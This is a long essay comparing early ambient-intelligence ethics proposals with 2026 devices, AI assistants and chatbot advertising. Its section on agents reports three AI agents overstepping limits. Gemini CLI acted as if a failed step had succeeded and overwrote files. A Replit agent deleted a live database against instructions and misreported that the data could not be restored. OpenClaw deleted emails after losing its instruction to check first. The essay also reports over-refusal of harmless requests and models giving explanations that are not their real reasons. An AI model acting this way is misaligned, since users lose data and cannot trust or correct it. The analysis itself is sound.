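*Amazon Workers Are Listening to What You Tell Alexa* (Price, 2019) relayed a follow-up Bloomberg story in which employees said that Alexa reviewers who could see a customer's coordinates could paste them into mapping software and find the house. This is hard to reconcile with Amazon's assurance that reviewers could not identify customers, though nothing indicated that employees had tried to track anyone down. The FTC's complaint also covered location data, which Amazon had kept for years.

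Phones later adopted a weaker form of the rule for place, but not for time. iPhone users have been able to give an app only their approximate location since 2020, and Android users since 2021. Devices everywhere still record exact times, and one sold as a memory aid can hardly do without them, since its owner will ask questions like "what did she say on Tuesday morning?"

### Switching off when idle

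Under the next rule, an application that does not need constant monitoring should switch itself off after a period of inactivity. The team's example was a camera that stops when a game ends. Smart speakers with wake words come close to this because they stop sending audio once a request is over, as do camera glasses that record short clips and then stop.

However, the words "does not need constant monitoring" exempt devices whose purpose requires it. Bee and the Limitless pendant, whose maker Meta bought in December 2025, listen all day to help their owners remember the day, and provide summaries, reminders and a searchable record. Langheinrich described such a "memory amplifier" in 2001, and the prediction of constant recording was correct for these products. Companies adopted the switch-off rule for devices that wait for commands, but it never applied to devices that listen all day, where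 it would have been most needed.

### Recall, a memory for the screen

Microsoft announced a similar memory for Windows, called Recall, in May 2024. It takes a picture of the screen every few seconds, extracts the text and lets the owner search for anything that has appeared there. Microsoft kept the pictures on the laptop, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont soon showed that the extracted text sat in an unencrypted database, and another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a tool that copied it out. Microsoft withdrew Recall in June, days before its planned launch.

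Microsoft released the redesigned version to testers in November 2024 and to the public in April 2025. It stays off until the owner turns it on, encrypts what it stores and requires a face, fingerprint or PIN to open. A filter is meant to leave out passwords and card numbers, but Tom's Hardware found in December 2024 that it still captured a card number typed into a plain text window. SWAMI's team had advised companies to adopt safeguards voluntarily, before bad publicity forced them to, but Microsoft, like Apple in 2019, acted only after the publicity.

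The redesign protects the laptop's owner but does little for people who send that owner messages. Signal, a messaging service that lets users make their messages disappear, began blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default in May 2025 because Microsoft had given app makers no proper way to opt out of Recall. Without the block, Recall could keep a message on the recipient's laptop after it had disappeared from Signal, so written conversations could also stop being fleeting.

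### Do bystanders notice the light?

The SWAMI team asked for a standard, concise warning whenever a device records sound or video or logs identity or health data. Device makers have mostly used a small light instead.

Experiments suggest that people often miss such lights. Portnoff, Lee, Egelman and colleagues, in *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), switched on a computer's webcam while people worked in front of it. Only 45 percent noticed the indicator light when their task was on the computer, and 5 percent when it was on paper. The study did not test glasses, but they seem unlikely to do better, because a passer-by has to spot a light on a stranger's moving face, perhaps in sunshine, and know what it means. Koelle, Wolf and Boll (2018), who studied body-worn cameras in *Beyond LED Status Lights*, also concluded that a status light was not enough. The Irish and Italian data protection authorities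 raised the same doubt in 2021 about Facebook's first Ray-Ban glasses, and complained that they had not been shown any field tests of the light.

For *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (2014), Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno wore a mock-up of the glasses in cafés and interviewed 31 people nearby about being recorded. Most were either indifferent or disliked the idea, and many wanted the wearer to ask permission first or wanted a way to block the device.

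A recording light is also easy to disable. In October 2025, 404 Media reported on a hobbyist who disabled the light on Meta's glasses for $60. Google has tried to prevent this in its own glasses, which go on sale on 10 December 2026, by making the light tamper-resistant, according to KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem* (2026). Covering the light blocks the camera, according to Pogorelec's *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (2026). A setup screen, shown in GadgetBond's *Google details privacy safeguards for its AI smart glasses* (2026), tells wearers not to record without permission or film in sensitive places, but it leaves wearers to ask for that permission themselves. The CNN report that KSL carried raises the question of what people can do once they know someone is recording them.

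Bystanders can sometimes step in. SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026) recounts a case from August, when people at a children's pool in Boston confronted a man they believed was filming with his sunglasses. Witnesses said his behaviour gave him away. He has pleaded not guilty to the charges that followed. Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, sees no need for special rules. Ambrose's *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses* (2026) describes the alarm as part of a recurring "tech panic cycle" and favours using existing laws against misuse, together with a general federal privacy law. But existing laws can punish a voyeur only after somebody has noticed one. On 13 October, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed the position of bystanders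 in an eight-page paper on smart glasses.

The warning rule is weakened. Lights are common, but each maker designs its own, and most bystanders will probably miss them.

### Cameras and body sensors for safety only

SWAMI was strictest about video cameras and physiological sensors, which the team considered the most threatening technologies. Body sensors reveal illness and even feelings. Cameras can record people in enclosed spaces where they expect to be alone, and a replay shows details nobody noticed at the time. The team wanted to restrict both to safety uses until software could recognise sensitive material and avoid recording it.

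Nobody adopted this rule. Video doorbells, camera glasses and watches that measure the pulse all went on general sale long before such software existed. Under a narrow reading of "safety", the rule would also have blocked uses that people value. Berry and colleagues reported in 2007 that SenseCam, a Microsoft camera that hung from the neck and took several hundred still pictures a day, helped a woman with severe memory loss. After reviewing the pictures, she could recall about 80 percent of recent events, against 49 percent with a written diary, and she kept the memories for months. Since 2024, blind people have been able to use Meta's glasses to call a volunteer who describes what is in front of them.

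The condition attached to the rule has aged better than the restriction. Early software for recognising sensitive material now exists, such as Recall's filter and the function in Google's glasses that obscures faces when the wearer consults the AI. As described, the glasses' function covers only those AI interactions, so a stranger's face in an ordinary video presumably stays visible. Komando (2026) reported in *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI* that Meta said in 2024 it could train its AI on images that users in the United States and Canada submitted to its assistant, and that in the autumn of 2026 senators were asking whether pictures of strangers ended up in the training data. Companies sold the cameras first and are adding the recognition afterwards, whereas SWAMI's team proposed the reverse order.

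### Keeping data close to where they arose

Langheinrich suspected that clear notices and explicit consent might prove unworkable, and suggested two simpler principles as fallbacks. Under "proximity", a device records only while its owner is present, so a recording coffee cup would switch itself off if its owner left it behind. People would have to get used to their friends' devices recording whatever the friends witnessed. Under "locality", information stays in the building where a device collected it, and anyone who wants it has to go there. He compared this to a village where everybody knows everything about each other, but the gossip loses value with distance.

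Glasses and pendants roughly satisfy proximity because people wear them, but Langheinrich had already recognized that the owner can play the recording to strangers afterwards. The companies differ most over locality. Apple processes Siri requests on the device where it can, including the audio on newer models. For larger tasks it uses Private Cloud Compute, servers that, according to the company, neither store the data nor let Apple see them. Apple publishes the servers' software so that outsiders can inspect it. This approach tries to limit who can read the data instead of where they go, which may be the best substitute for locality when a model is too large for a phone.

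Amazon moved in the opposite direction on 28 March 2025, when it ended "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", an option that had let some Echo owners keep their commands on the device. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, the company said that its new generative AI features rely on cloud processing and that fewer than 0.03 percent of customers used the option. The option had worked on only three models, in English and in the United States, so the small number partly reflects how few people could choose it. Speakers do lack the computing power to run large AI models, as an expert quoted in WashU's *How Alexa is listening* confirms, but that doesn't explain why simple commands, which those three models had handled themselves, now had to leave the house. Speakers have not adopted the principle of locality, and phones apply it only in a weakened form, with Apple coming closest to it.

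### The price of refusing

SWAMI's last rule was that people should be able to disconnect without seeming to hide, so nobody should be able to tell why a person is offline. This protects people from subtle pressure to give up their privacy, since those who have to explain why they want it will often not bother.

The rule has not been adopted, and recording devices mostly fail this test. An Echo glows red when its microphone is off, which helps the owner but also alerts everyone else in the room. When almost nobody chooses a setting, the few who do also stand out, at least to the company. Langheinrich defined anonymity as being indistinguishable within a group and noted that larger groups protect people better.

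People who refuse recording can also lose features. Echo owners who do not let Amazon save their recordings lose Voice ID, which recognises who is speaking and personalises the answers, according to the company's email in Tom's Guide's *Amazon is removing this privacy feature from its Echo smart speakers*. That is a small loss, and some of it is unavoidable, since a speaker can't recognise a voice without keeping some record of it. Video meetings are closer to Langheinrich's building. When a host starts recording on Zoom, participants can accept or leave the meeting. Langheinrich proposed in 2001 muting and blurring only those who object, but Zoom does not offer this.

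Wearable assistants can record bystanders who haven't agreed to it. California forbids recording a confidential conversation unless everyone in it consents, but the law relies on the person wearing a recording pendant to ask. If the wearer doesn't, a friend who would rather not be recorded has to notice the pendant and ask the wearer to take it off. Asking reveals the friend's wish for privacy, which the SWAMI team wanted people to be able to keep to themselves.

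## Machines that guess wishes or overrule their users

Ambient intelligence needed recordings of people to infer what they wanted, so that machines could act without waiting for instructions. Critics warned that such machines might misread their owners or enforce rules that the owners could not switch off. For years, few products acted independently enough to test either warning, but assistants that remember their users and can send, buy and delete things now do.

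### Gaining control by giving it away

In *Proactive Computing* (2000), David Tennenhouse argued for letting machines act on their own. He had directed computing research at DARPA, the American military's research agency, before joining Intel. By his count, manufacturers would ship more than eight billion processors that year, and only about 2 percent would go into computers that people sit in front of. Nobody could give orders to hundreds of devices, and some, such as antilock brakes, must react faster than any person can. He therefore wanted to move people from inside the loop, where the computer waits for each command, to "above the loop", where they supervise and set policy. He thought it reasonable to plan for millions of software agents per user. He acknowledged that this raised questions of delegation, safety and accountability, but put them outside the scope of the article.

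Brey saw ambient intelligence as a bargain in which people hand small decisions to machines and gain better control of important ones. He called it a paradox that "control is to be gained by giving it away", and asked whether people would gain more than they lost. He granted that a stereo that starts at a snap of the fingers is easier to control, that devices can supply useful information, and that a house can take over tedious chores. But a device may act on a wrong inference. Even if it does the right thing, its owner may first have to negotiate with it, and may feel pressure not to contradict something that is supposed to know him well. Sellers could also take away control by influencing a device's guesses.

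Brey connected this with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between freedom from interference and self-mastery. These are plain names for Berlin's terms, which the preprint of Brey's article swaps partway through. A device interferes with its owner if it orders wine he doesn't want, but if it convinces him that he wants the wine, it weakens his self-mastery and he is less likely to complain.

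### Brey's dilemma

Brey argued that the owner loses control however well the device guesses. His argument has five steps:

1. A device that acts on guesses about its owner either gets them wrong fairly often or gets them right nearly every time.
2. If it gets them wrong fairly often, it keeps doing things the owner does not want.
3. If it gets them right nearly every time, its reasoning may well be so complex that it cannot explain its conclusions.
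4. When an unexplained conclusion conflicts with the owner's own judgement, he must distrust either the device or himself.
5. So he loses control in both cases.

Brey imagined a device that decides, for reasons it cannot give, that its owner wants two hundred bottles of Chardonnay.

The step from 4 to 5 is the weakest. Patients trust doctors whose reasoning they cannot follow, and they keep control as long as they can refuse treatment. An owner who can easily cancel the Chardonnay has lost little. Brey considered this objection and listed actions that users can easily correct among the conditions for a well-designed device, but he doubted that designers would meet all the conditions together. The argument also does not cover devices that ask before they act.

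### What behaviour says about wishes

Søraker and Brey (2007), in the International Review of Information Ethics' *Ethical Challenges of Ubiquitous Computing*, explained why machines that watch people would often guess badly. They argued that ambient intelligence assumes behaviour alone reveals what someone wants, a view most psychologists and philosophers of mind reject. Someone who reaches for a cup of coffee may want coffee, but she may instead want the cup, believe it contains tea, or fear that a child will spill it. Someone who does want coffee will leave the cup alone if she thinks it is too hot. An observer therefore needs to know a good deal about her beliefs to infer her wishes reliably from her movements.

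Early writing on ambient intelligence ethics cited a scene by Weiser in which a bedroom device treats a sleeper's restless rolling as a sign that she will soon want coffee. In Weiser's story, though, the alarm clock only guesses when to ask "Coffee?", and the woman decides by mumbling yes.

Søraker and Brey also expected people to adapt to their devices by making their gestures clear and predictable, as when training a pet, because the software was unlikely to become more intelligent than most pets. That forecast was wrong, as people can now tell an assistant in one sentence what a device of 2007 would have had to work out from their movements. But an always-on assistant that acts unprompted still has to work out a lot from behaviour.

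*Dark scenarios* shows the difficulty in a story about Maruja, an estate agent on her lunch break. She is walking to the park with a takeaway sandwich while messages arrive on a screen in her sleeve. Her avatar, the software that filters and suggests things for her, recommends a well-priced Chinese restaurant. Maruja doesn't like Chinese food and already has lunch, but the avatar has no record of the sandwich because she paid cash. She is annoyed that she has to think of everything, and after another advertisement she blocks all messages except emergencies. Later she learns that her boss phoned twice and that a good friend was in a pub nearby.

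According to the SWAMI team's analysis, the avatar misjudged Maruja's taste, didn't know about the sandwich, and was influenced by the low price. Better reasoning might correct its judgment of her taste, but only more data would have revealed the sandwich. Maruja could have provided that data by paying by card, but she would have given up some privacy to avoid a bad suggestion. Her only effective control was far too blunt, since blocking the restaurant meant blocking her friend.

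### How well assistants guess in 2026

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *JARVIS-Bench*, measured how well language models can infer someone's preferences from a record of their daily life. Over 28 to 44 days, 42 participants logged things like meals, work, shopping and exercise, and each answered 100 questions about their preferences. The researchers gave the logs to 54 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and had them choose one of four answers to each question, so random guessing would score 25 percent. The best model scored 55.0 percent with the full log, and 73.2 percent when it also had a profile of the participant and a deliberately vague summary of the survey answers.

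These numbers may slightly overstate the models' accuracy. About half of the events in each log are synthetic, and the researchers planted clues in them to some of the harder answers. When they removed the clues, accuracy in the condition with the most information fell by 3 to 6 points. Real assistants, however, can read emails and calendars that these models did not have. Brey also reported enthusiasts' claim that computers might come to know people better than people know themselves, but the benchmark cannot test this because it treats people's own answers as the truth.

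An assistant that is right 55 percent of the time is useful for making suggestions but not for acting without asking. Brey's prediction that devices would often guess wrong has therefore held, even for models far more capable than he could have expected. The test's result is less clear for Søraker and Brey. The logs improved the models' guesses much more than the participants' descriptions of themselves did, so behaviour, though imperfect evidence, may still be better than a personality questionnaire.

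Models do much better when people say what they want. In *LifeSim* (2026), a test with simulated users, models could handle stated intentions even over long histories but were substantially worse at intentions they had to infer. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) reports that even capable models followed preferences less well as conversations got longer and people expressed them less directly. The models also had trouble applying learned preferences to new kinds of situations.

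An assistant can also know a true fact about someone and use it badly. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reviews research on "over-personalization", in which assistants bring up irrelevant personal details, repeat them, carry them from one part of life into another, or use them to flatter. To study whether a memory should affect a particular answer, the paper had to collect users' judgements of different versions of the same answer.

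### Do people accept wrong guesses?

In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), participants saw what AI had inferred from their phone data. They were slightly more comfortable with accurate inferences than with inaccurate ones (a weak rank correlation of 0.263). When an accurate inference did bother them, they mostly said that the information was private.

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, had 18 regular ChatGPT users judge 215 inferences that a model had drawn from their own chats. The participants were more curious than distressed, but most found at least one inference uncomfortable, either because it misrepresented them or because they did not want it used that way. Some wanted wrong inferences corrected or removed. The study was small and relied on a special tool to display the inferences. Ordinary users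 rarely see what an assistant has concluded about them, so they have little chance to object.

People may accept a wrong conclusion even when they can see it. In 2017 Springer, Hollis and Whittaker gave people a program that supposedly judged how positive or negative their writing was. The ratings were random, but many users trusted them. This is close to what Brey feared, except that the program did not need to be good at guessing for users to trust it.

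Explanations do not solve the problem by themselves either. Brey expected very capable devices to be unable to explain their conclusions. Language models will explain anything on request, but the explanation may not be the real reason. Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct answer was always "A". The models then tended to choose A for new questions too, and gave plausible reasons that never mentioned the pattern. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was correct. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had better results when the explanation made checking the answer much easier than doing the task. The tool that Monteiro and colleagues built is promising because it makes each inference easy to check by linking it to the chat messages behind it. A user can see at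 a glance that "may feel work pressure while sick" comes from a request for help with a sick note.

Brey expected devices to be either unreliable or impossible to understand, but the assistants of 2026 are both somewhat unreliable and hard to understand. Users' ability to refuse or reverse what the assistants do is therefore more important than he suggested.

### The right for the last word

Pallas and Spiekermann (2005), in *Technology Paternalism*, asked how people could keep control in fully automated surroundings and proposed a general "right for the last word". Kinder, Ball and Busby (2007), in *Ubiquitous technologies, cultural logics and paternalism in industrial workplaces*, quote the 2006 version of Pallas and Spiekermann's paper, which defines technology paternalism as "uncontrolled autonomous action of machines" that the owners of the objects cannot overrule.

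Spiekermann and Pallas's familiar example is the car that beeps until the driver fastens the seat belt. It fits the definition only loosely, since a stubborn driver can put up with the noise. Brey's example of a car whose door will not open in a no-parking zone fits better. Because machines only follow rules that someone has written, Spiekermann and Pallas looked for the real paternalists among engineers, marketers and regulators. They also pointed out that users' right to the last word conflicts with the aim of making computers disappear, because people can only control what they notice.

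They allowed exceptions, but wanted designers to consider each one very carefully. In *Technology paternalism, ubicomp and the role of exceptions*, Nova gives a reason to take unusual cases seriously. Software that learns an old woman's routine might call an ambulance because she has not opened her fridge for two weeks, when she has gone to visit her grandson.

The SWAMI team turned the same idea into two requirements in *Safeguards*. Users should have quick, easy ways to override any automatic action, and should be able to return the system to a stable earlier state. For example, if a shopping application adds beer to every list because someone happened to buy it every week, the user should be able to restore the application to its state before it picked up this pattern. Waiting for it to learn otherwise would be slower and more annoying.

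Søraker and Brey doubted that manual override was a general solution. People who constantly correct a system lose its convenience, and many who never learned to program a video recorder would go along with whatever the device did. Skilled users would therefore have more control than everyone else.

### What users can stop or undo today

The most common override for AI agents is the approval prompt, which pauses the agent until the user agrees to an action. Users make the final decision, but often without enough information to make it well. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares current products and finds that some show little more than "Allow this action?", while many of the others show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short command that looks routine but runs a setup script, so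 approving it permits whatever the script contains.

People were bad at deciding what to permit before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites an Android study by Felt and colleagues (2012), which found that only 17 percent of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app. It also cites Böhme and Köpsell (2010), who showed that people accept a consent dialog more readily when it looks like a familiar licence agreement.

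Agents ask for permission far more often than app stores did. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93 percent of permission prompts. They may still have read the prompts, since most of the actions were probably harmless. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examined how software practitioners make these decisions, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and 80 of them involved users who had allowed actions without prompts. These users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

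Tennenhouse would have expected this, since he doubted that people could stay in the loop and proposed that they set policy from above it instead. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested something similar by having one group of participants write standing rules on what an agent could do, what it could not do, and when it had to ask. These rules blocked fewer overreaching actions than the two designs they were compared with, although the difference was statistically reliable for only one. Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that agents in this group carried out. Most of the trouble came from rules that told the agent to ask, because these put the decision off until the user was in the middle of a task.

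A compromise is to interrupt people only for risky actions. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security* reported that this still existed only in research prototypes, but Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a separate model checks the agent's actions, comes close.

Other controls limit or repair damage. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in 2025, a buyer can sign an instruction with a maximum price before an agent shops alone. Such a limit would stop an order for two hundred bottles of Chardonnay but not one unwanted bottle every week. Claude Code saves checkpoints that let users undo the agent's own file edits, but not deletions made through a system command. Sent emails usually cannot be recalled after half a minute. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone, which would help people focus on those that cannot.

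Users of the big chatbots can partly solve the beer problem by reading the list of facts stored about them and deleting individual entries. Monteiro and colleagues distinguish memory, the facts taken from what a user said, from inference, the conclusions drawn from those facts. Deleting "buys beer every week" does not remove the conclusion that someone drinks too much, and an assistant with access to the shopping receipts could easily learn about the beer again.

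Refusals are the clearest case of a machine that users cannot overrule. A model that declines a request usually has no override, though the user can often go elsewhere. Refusals to help with harm to others are easy to defend, but models have also refused harmless requests. Röttger and colleagues (2023) found that one version of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused more than a third of the safe questions in their test, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program.

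Today's agents weaken both the last word that Spiekermann and Pallas wanted users to have and the easy override that SWAMI called for. Nearly every agent lets its users refuse, but often at a time and in a form that make a considered refusal unlikely. The ability to return to an earlier state is also weakened, because it works for some files and stored facts but not for conclusions the agent has drawn or messages it has sent.

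### Agents that did more than their users wanted

Three well-known cases show how these controls fail. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works through typed commands, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded. It moved each file to the same non-existent place, so each one overwrote the last. The agent had interpreted his wish correctly but was wrong about the state of the computer, much as Maruja's avatar was wrong about her lunch.

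The same month, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told it to make no further changes, but it deleted a live database with records on more than a thousand executives and companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data. He found that he could, but a user who believed the agent would have given up. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, so that protecting live data no longer depended on the agent following instructions.

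In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email and told it to check with her before acting. It had behaved well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and when the agent compressed its record of the conversation to save space, it lost her instruction to check first and began deleting emails. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

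In *User Control in Ubiquitous Computing*, Spiekermann repeated earlier researchers' advice that agents should always offer a quick way to pause and resume, give reasons for their suggestions, and take over decisions only gradually. Yue had handed over decisions gradually, but she had no quick pause that worked. Both she and Lemkin had given their agents the right instruction in advance, but it was only text for the agent to interpret, and nothing outside the agent enforced it.

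These are individual accounts from people who knew a lot about software, and they are not evidence of how often such things happen. But they show that an agent can exceed its instructions without misjudging what its user wants, a possibility Brey's dilemma does not cover.

### When overruling people protects them

Spiekermann and Pallas thought a machine should overrule someone only if the person's action would harm others. They thought a drill should run even if its user isn't wearing safety glasses, because the risk is personal. Kinder and colleagues, who spent two years studying a British road maintenance company, found this too simple. An injured worker can sue the employer, and clients may require the employer to enforce safety rules, so working without glasses rarely affects only the worker.

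Safety rules can also protect workers from their managers. Kinder and colleagues followed two men repairing potholes, who judged that they needed two more people to divert traffic while they filled the holes in the middle of the road. Management wanted them to get on with the work, and in the end they filled those holes anyway, one working while the other watched for cars. No smart machine was involved, but the case suggests that a rule nobody on site can waive would protect workers from pressure to waive it.

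Automatic emergency braking is an example of justified overruling. It has one narrow task and acts when the driver has no time to decide, and drivers can usually override it by steering or accelerating. Research by American insurers has found that it prevents about half of front-to-rear collisions. Boeing's MCAS software for the 737 MAX is a counterexample. Relying on a single faulty sensor, it repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down against the pilots' efforts, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. The pilots had not been properly told about the system and had very little time to work out how to stop it.

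The drill, the brakes and the aircraft suggest that a machine may overrule its user when the harm would fall on others, or when it would be severe and there is no time to ask, provided that its evidence is reliable and people know how to stop it. Assistants seldom face split-second emergencies, so they can usually delay an action, which is a mild form of overruling. If an agent is about to empty a mailbox or transfer someone's savings, a compulsory delay of a few hours, even after the user has clicked "approve", would be a minor inconvenience to a user who meant it and could prevent a serious loss if the click was a mistake.

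## Assistants that also serve sellers

An assistant can guess its user's wishes correctly and stay within its permissions while also serving the interests of a seller, its maker or an employer. Brey counted this as a separate way for users to lose control.

### George's mirror

In Brey's scenario, set ten years ahead, George gets up for work and his bathroom mirror reminds him of a dentist appointment. It then says that he and his wife look really tired and that he has been working too hard for months. It has looked for a way to relieve his stress and recommends eight days in Hawaii. The mirror has already checked with his employer's AI that the company can spare him, and Sun Travel offers the trip for $900 if he presses "yes" within ten minutes.

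Everything in this speech could be true. George may well be exhausted, and the price may be good. But shorter working hours, a visit to the doctor or a quiet week at home might have done more for him, and nobody pays to have the mirror suggest those. Brey expected smart objects to highlight needs with commercial potential and play down the rest.

George knows that a seller is behind an ordinary advertisement. But he has used the mirror in the mornings for years, and it is usually right about dentist appointments, so he is inclined to believe it about holidays. Brey argued that firms could take advantage of this trust. They would first "convince" the device, which would then persuade its owner. It would help firms to know the personal information the device holds, and it would be "even better" for them to influence the algorithms that decide what George needs, either by working with the developers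 at the design stage or later over the network. Brey accepted that engineers could in principle build devices that serve only their users, but he doubted that companies would, since new ways of selling were part of the reason for developing ambient intelligence.

In his account, the profile was therefore only the second most effective means of influence. Enthusiasts gave it more weight. *Persuasion in Ambient Intelligence*, which Aarts of Philips co-wrote, listed the ability to interpret differences between users as one reason ambient systems could persuade better than older technology.

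### The doll that bought its own clothes

George has to press a button, a step the consulting firm Accenture was already working to remove under the name "silent commerce". Its chief scientist, Glover Ferguson, used the term broadly to mean a world where every product carries a radio tag and passes information about itself to computers (RFID Journal's *Get Ready for Reality Online* (2003)). Brey discussed the narrower and more troubling part of the idea, in which objects buy things themselves on their owners' authority.

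Accenture demonstrated a Barbie doll that, according to CRN's *Barbie Gets a Credit Card All Her Own*, detected nearby objects fitted with chips and issued purchasing instructions for the ones she was "configured to like". Martin Illsley of Accenture expected such decision-making objects to open up "huge marketing opportunities". In the version Brey quotes, the doll compares the clothes around her with her wardrobe, orders straight from the manufacturer and pays with the child's pocket money, possibly without the owner knowing. This hardly fits the condition that owners authorise the purchases, because a child can't give meaningful authority for shopping she doesn't know about, and whoever configures the doll's taste is also likely to be selling the clothes. Accenture also built a Magic Wardrobe, which based merchants' offers on the clothes a person already owned (Live Science's *New 'Magic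 Wardrobe' Simplifies Shopping*).

The products that followed were more mundane. From 2016, printers and washing machines could reorder ink and detergent through an Amazon service when supplies ran low. Owners chose the product in advance, so they risked little more than an unwanted delivery, but the order always went to Amazon. The closest case to the doll was an accident in January 2017, when a six-year-old in Dallas asked her family's Echo for a dollhouse and one arrived, along with four pounds of cookies. After a San Diego television presenter repeated the story on air, viewers complained that their own Echos had tried to order dollhouses.

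### Verbeek's answer

Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher of technology, thought critics of persuasive machines were asking for the impossible, because technology has always shaped choices, as speed bumps do. In *Ambient Intelligence and Persuasive Technology* (2009), he therefore called the debate over whether such influence is desirable at all a rearguard action. Drawing on Michel Foucault, he defined freedom as the ability to develop a relationship to outside influences, which nobody can escape. He wanted users to find out how a particular device shapes them and to experiment with it, and designers to make explicit the standards they build in.

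Verbeek's best evidence is a trial in Tilburg, where a system automatically held cars to the legal speed limit. Resistance was expected, but most of the drivers praised the system and enjoyed the calmer way of driving they had settled into. Verbeek also discusses the Persuasive Mirror, a bathroom mirror that distorts users' reflections to show what their habits will do to their health. He points out that even this well-meant device contains a contestable idea of a good life, and that it would have strongly discouraged the way Jim Morrison lived.

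Verbeek's answer works for the Persuasive Mirror because its user knows what it is for. But if the Tilburg system had also slowed cars down outside restaurants that paid for the service, drivers who did not know this could not have taken up any relation to it. His idea of freedom therefore explains rather well what is wrong with George's mirror, but it depends on disclosure, which somebody with a hidden interest will want to avoid. The designers he discusses mostly aim at health, safety or saving fuel and have little reason to conceal it. Even if George knew about the commission, he could not tell which recommendations it had changed. Verbeek's answer therefore meets Brey's objection only if people learn of the interest and that knowledge affects their choices. Later experiments tested both conditions.

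### Advertising in ChatGPT

In May 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described ads as a last resort. OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for users of the free version and of Go, its cheapest subscription. By the end of August the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By late October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*), up from 20,000 in late August (The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*).

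The ads are labeled and appear below ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI states that they do not influence those answers. A separate system selects them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), it turns the conversation into search queries and numerical codes to look up possible ads. A language model trained for the purpose also interprets the chat and suggests ads. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that this model considers several turns of the conversation and that an auction follows.

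*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes the auction as second-price and weighted by relevance. In the textbook version, each bid is multiplied by the ad's relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. If a hotel bids $4 with a relevance of 0.5, it scores 2. A tour operator that bids $3 with a relevance of 0.9 scores 2.7 and wins, paying 2 divided by 0.9, or about $2.22. A seller can thus beat a higher bidder by matching more closely what the user has just been talking about.

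In Brey's terms, sellers do have to convince a machine, but OpenAI has kept that machine separate from the assistant. With this setup, George's mirror would tell him honestly that he looked tired, and a card underneath would advertise a trip to Hawaii.

How far the ads draw on his profile depends on settings. According to the pledges Battelle (2026) quoted in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to ads, while advertisers see only totals such as views and clicks. In *ChatGPT-Werbung*, Cornelißen (2026) found three modes for the EU in OpenAI's privacy policy. Personalised ads use earlier chats and require consent. Generic ads use the current chat, location, time of day and type of device. The third mode is a free version with no ads but extra restrictions. The same day, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Free ChatGPT users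 get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that ads follow the current topic and not past chats or memories. This contradicts the other two accounts unless it describes only the generic mode, which seems the most likely explanation.

OpenAI also has a rule that might have protected George. Its system assesses whether a conversation is suitable for advertising, to keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable or sensitive moments (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026)). An exhausted man talking about his marriage and workload might qualify, if the system detected it. But OpenAI can revise the rule. Southern (2026) counted four changes to the advertising rules between March and August, when some health and finance ads became acceptable (*OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*). Battelle noticed that OpenAI had from the start reserved the right to add new formats and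 buying models, and he expected the modest first version to grow into something that would make Instagram look tame.

Delta Vacations, a holiday seller, was one of the first companies to test Amazon-run ads in ChatGPT (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon Ads gains a ChatGPT ad surface as Delta Vacations tests first*).

Under the policy OpenAI described in the spring, people who pay more for ChatGPT see no ads. Dots, OpenAI's most independent agents, start at $20 a month, so their users are probably also people whom advertisers cannot reach in ChatGPT. Anthropic has pledged to keep conversations with Claude free of ads, sponsored links and unsolicited product placements for everyone. For now, people who can afford it can mostly pay to avoid assistants that also serve sellers.

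### Meta and Amazon

In October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and ads they see on its platforms, including Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chats about hiking may later see ads for boots. Users could not opt out, though Meta excluded topics such as religion, health and political views, and did not at first apply the change in the EU, Britain or South Korea. This is a clear example of Brey's profile lever. The assistant doesn't recommend the boots, so it lends no authority to the seller, but Meta uses what the user confided to the assistant to choose the ads.

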